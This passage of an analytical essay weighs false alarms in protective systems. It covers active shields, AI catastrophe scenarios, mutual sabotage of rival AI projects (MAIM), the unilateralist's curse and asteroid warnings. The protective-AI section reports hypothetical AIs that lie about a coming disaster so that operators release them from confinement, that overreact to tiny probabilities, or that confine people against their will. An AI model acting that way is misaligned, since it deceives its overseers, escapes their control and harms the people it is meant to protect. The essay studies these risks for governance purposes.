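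Mutual policing creates another type of false alarm. For example, four shields could wrongly classify the fifth as rogue and attack it. The fifth would register an unprovoked assault and might fight back under its own rules. The American and Soviet warning systems interacted in a similar way, but people decided how to respond. An enemy could also start such a fight by feeding false readings to the sensors, a weakness the institute calls the "Oracle Problem".

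The institute acknowledges that the transition from the present world to this one would be hard. A state that expected a rival to deploy a shield first might attack beforehand, and the institute has "no simple answer" to that. It also admits to a "great fear" that a shield would turn out to be a permanent military takeover.

### Protective AI that causes harm

A powerful AI system might run the protection itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested an "AI Nanny", which would watch the world and hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger think humanity may need some global control system to stop thousands of potential bioterrorists, so delaying one would have a downside. They also think such a system could easily become an oppressive dictatorship,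 and that a society under it might be fragile enough to collapse completely.

Several of the AI catastrophes on their list involve systems meant to protect people. An AI might falsely predict a disaster so that its operators would release it from confinement to prevent the disaster. The warning system would then be the adversary, and its operators would need evidence that hadn't passed through that system.

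An AI could also overreact without lying or making a factual mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger describe one that gives too much weight to very unlikely events with enormous consequences. The action threshold, F / (F + M), shows how this would happen. Suppose responding to a false threat would kill a million people, and the AI believes that ignoring a real one would lead to the loss of a billion billion future lives. It would respond whenever it put the chance of a real threat above 1 in a trillion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so in practice errors in its estimate would determine whether it acted. If it considered the possible harm infinite, it would respond at any probability above zero.

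Some protective responses would be bad even if the danger were real. One AI on the list keeps people in prison-like conditions so that they can't be physically injured. Even if its injury forecasts were perfectly accurate, the people inside would object to being confined, and they might have no way to change its instructions.

Switching off a protective system can also be dangerous. If one AI ran both the world's defences and its essential services, a fault that halted it would stop them all at once. Baum describes the same problem in a system that needs no AI. Aircraft could reduce global warming by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles would fall out within about five to ten years, so the flights would have to continue. If a war or pandemic stopped them, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the particles,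 and a population already in trouble would face a second catastrophe. People might therefore keep a protective system running long after they came to regret starting it.

Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating the probabilities of their scenarios to future work, and they consider it unlikely that a dominant AI would halt at a late stage. Many of the scenarios assume an AI far more capable than its makers, but the two most relevant failures don't require such an AI. The vaccine advisers of 1976 also ignored the harm of a needless response, and hospitals and airlines lost essential computers in 2024 when CrowdStrike's protective software crashed them.

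### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a response with no central operator. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to gain lasting dominance, perhaps by secretly degrading the training of a model or, in the extreme, by destroying a data centre. If every power expected this, none would try for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

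In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that the temptation to sabotage will exist in any case and that the right measures could make it stabilising. The original proposal includes clear ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what a data centre is doing.

MAIM defines threats unusually loosely for a warning system. A state acts when it perceives a project as an imminent threat to its survival. Each state decides for itself what counts as such a threat and can change its mind without telling anyone. If it is wrong, it attacks a project that posed no such danger, and the victim may retaliate. Only the attacking state's own leaders could call off the attack.

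Critics focus on this trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls the red lines for AI development unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's progress. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

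AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* identifies another difference between nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, and MAIM, which relies on preventive attack. This matters for false alarms because a country with missile submarines can wait for explosions before it retaliates, but a country that wants to stop a rival from building a dominant AI has to act on a forecast of what an unfinished project will become. After a successful attack, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

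Better information would help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage is stable only if states can see much of each other's AI projects. They probably can while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but that requirement could change. The projects would also need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them.

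Stronger security could make a false alarm more destructive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack. If a government wrongly suspected a rival, it could no longer just spoil a training run, which the rival could repeat. It would have to either do nothing or bomb a data centre.

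The openness that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend would reduce both false alarms and missed threats. It is the most useful part of their proposal. Governments could adopt it without threatening sabotage, but a state that faced no such threat would have less reason to give rivals access.

### One system or many

Under MAIM, any state that became alarmed could act alone. If five states each independently intervened in 1% of harmless cases, at least one would intervene in 4.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁵). With 20 states, this would rise to 18%, and with 100, to 63%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Bostrom explains that it can arise even when all the actors have the same goal, because their evidence and reasoning differ partly by chance and only one of them has to reach the wrong conclusion.

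A single system with the same error rate would wrongly intervene in only 1% of cases, but it would have no backup when it missed a threat. If each system misses 10% of real threats, five that independently watch for the same threat would all miss only 1 in 100,000. If three of the five had to agree before anyone acted, the rates of wrongful intervention and missed threats would both be below 1%, unless a shared fault misled the systems together.

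The comparison also depends on how far each system's response reaches. In the next table, a wrong intervention across the whole world does 100 units of harm, and one across a fifth of the world does 20. The table's figures are averages per harmless case.

| | Five systems that act alone | One global system |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the five can affect only its own fifth of the world** | 5 × 1% × 20 = 1 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
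| **Each of the five can affect the whole world** | 5 × 1% × 100 = 5 | 1% × 100 = 1 |

If each system affects only its own region, five regional systems would do the same average harm as one global system. They would make small mistakes more often, while the global system would occasionally make a very large one. The small mistakes are probably preferable, because unaffected regions could send help and learn from the error. If the five systems' errors were independent, all five would wrongly intervene together in only one in 10 billion cases. But if any one system could affect everybody, as a state could by dimming the sun, it would be much safer to have a single global system or to require the regional systems to agree before acting.

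Regional systems lose their advantage in detection when a local threat can spread worldwide. If a new pathogen appears in an area that only one of the five systems monitors, and that system has a 10% chance of missing it, the other four do nothing to reduce that chance. Bostrom similarly says that one state without adequate safeguards could endanger the rest. The systems can back each other up only if they overlap, so countries would have to let others monitor their territory.

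These calculations treat error rates as fixed, but people can sometimes lower them. Operators of separate systems can compare their results with one another's, which the operator of a single system could not do. If that operator held enough power, people might not dare to report its mistakes. The strongest reason for a single system is therefore the curse, which applies most clearly to responses that cannot be confined to one place.

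### Asteroid warning reports but does not act

Asteroid warning is close to a single global system, and it works well. Telescopes around the world send their observations to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. NASA's Sentry software automatically recalculates orbits as new observations arrive and checks for possible impacts over the next century. European groups run their own calculations, which catch software errors but mostly use the same observations.

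The results are public. The Torino scale combines the chance of an impact with its energy and runs from 0, for no real hazard, to 10, for a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe. Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which accounts for the base rate by comparing an asteroid's chance of impact with the chance that some other object at least as large will hit the Earth first. If an asteroid's chance of impact crosses the International Asteroid Warning Network's 1% threshold, the network only notifies governments.

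The network still misses some objects. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. No telescope detected it beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the sun.

Astronomers came close to a serious false alarm on 13 January 2004. An automated telescope in New Mexico had recorded four positions of a new object, and the Minor Planet Center posted a predicted path so that others could look for it. Such a short series of positions fitted very different orbits, but the posted one had the object heading almost straight for the Earth. Steven Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated about a 1-in-4 chance that it would hit within days. An object that close would have been roughly 30 metres wide, large enough to cause serious damage if it exploded over a city.

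Some of the astronomers discussed whether to alert the authorities that night. Brian Warner, an amateur astronomer in Colorado, then searched the part of the sky where the object would have to be if it was about to hit, and found nothing. Further observations showed that the asteroid was about 500 metres wide and passed some 12 million kilometres from Earth, about 30 times as far away as the moon.

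The 1-in-4 figure was probably too high from the start. It was based on the share of orbits fitting the four positions that led to the Earth, with little allowance for how rare such impacts are. Warner's check needed one clear patch of sky and a few hours, and it would have given a different result if the danger had been real. NASA later built another program, Scout, to assess new objects within minutes.

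Governments had much more time with asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, between the network's first notification and its final one, which all but ruled out an impact. The asteroid reached 3 on the Torino scale. Only Apophis has scored higher, reaching 4 in December 2004.

Estimates for newly discovered asteroids often rise and fall like this. Early observations limit the asteroid's future position to a long, thin region. Suppose that region is a million kilometres long and includes the Earth, which is about 12,750 kilometres wide. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shrink the region to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Further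 observations usually exclude the Earth from the region, and the chance drops to zero. Astronomers should therefore expect the estimated chance to rise during the first weeks even for most asteroids that will miss.

An impact on the moon remained possible, and by June 2025 NASA put the chance at 4.3%. People on the ground would have been safe, but debris could have damaged satellites. Researchers studied missions to break up the asteroid, including some with nuclear explosives. None of the missions would have launched before late 2029. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and the following month NASA announced that it would miss the moon by about 21,000 kilometres. An automated system set to respond at 4% would have started an expensive and risky mission against an asteroid that posed no threat.

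Waiting was safe because the asteroid couldn't react, each observation improved the forecast, and the missions didn't have to launch for years. But the timing was also partly lucky. The asteroid was moving away when astronomers discovered it, and by the middle of 2025 it was too faint for telescopes on the ground to observe again until 2028. If the chance of hitting the Earth had still been 3% when it faded, governments would have had to begin preparing a mission without knowing whether they needed it.

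Epidemics, missile attacks and secret AI projects lack some of these advantages. A secret AI project may become harder to detect as its builders learn what rivals are looking for, and inspecting it can seem hostile in a way that tracking an asteroid does not.

Separating warning from action also protects against misuse. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push harmless ones towards it. They thought a permanent deflection system might be more dangerous than the asteroids, since dangerous asteroids are rare. Even a well-intended push might, if it was too weak, move the point of impact from one country to another, so the decision to try belongs with governments that can be held accountable for it.

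### Safeguards and their cost in speed

A separate decision to act on a warning takes time. Governments have time to spend months discussing an asteroid that is eight years away, but if self-replicating machines double in number every hour, a three-hour discussion leaves eight times as many to destroy.

Starting with mild, reversible steps limits the harm of a false alarm. Bostrom's officer talks to a suspect before sending the police. A state worried about a rival's AI could first ask for an inspection, then interfere with a training run, and only then consider destroying a building. But these steps also give a real attacker time. Three ten-minute stages would take up the whole flight of an intercontinental missile. If the first step does almost no harm, as when a laboratory supplier holds a suspicious order for a day, a machine can take it immediately while people consider the next one.

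A response can also begin in one place and expand only after people have checked the result, as CrowdStrike's updates now do. This approach would help little against a pathogen that had already reached several continents.

Outside review can happen before or after a response. Bostrom suggests that 100 randomly chosen citizens could watch anonymous footage of a suspicious act and send it to the authorities if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. If each viewer independently misjudged 5% of harmless clips, the group would forward about 3% of them. If each misjudged 10%, it would forward 55%, so the safeguard would depend heavily on how alarming innocent behaviour looked. Gathering the votes would also take minutes at best.

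Reviewing a response afterwards does not delay it, but can only prevent later mistakes. Foresight Institute proposes that every machine able to kill should carry a recorder, and that the footage should become public after a delay. It would accept a delay of 20 years at first and then press for a shorter one. Waiting 20 years would protect military secrets, but the footage would come too late to help correct a fault in a system that acts every day. Independent inspectors could see the footage within days without publishing it.

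Emergency powers should end on a fixed date unless a body other than the operator renews them. This doesn't slow the first response, but a deadlocked legislature could let protection lapse during a real threat. Stopping sun-blocking flights abruptly could also be disastrous, so that programme would need to be phased out over many years. Surveillance cameras could stay in place after the law authorising them expired. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a network would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Removing the equipment would deal with that danger, but rebuilding it could take years, and Bostrom argues for having it because some threats might leave only hours to respond.

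For a threat that moves too fast for people, engineers would have to set most of the limits beforehand. They could restrict an active shield to a short list of known targets in a defined area, and have it stop after a set time unless people authorised it to continue. Such a shield would miss any threat not on the list.
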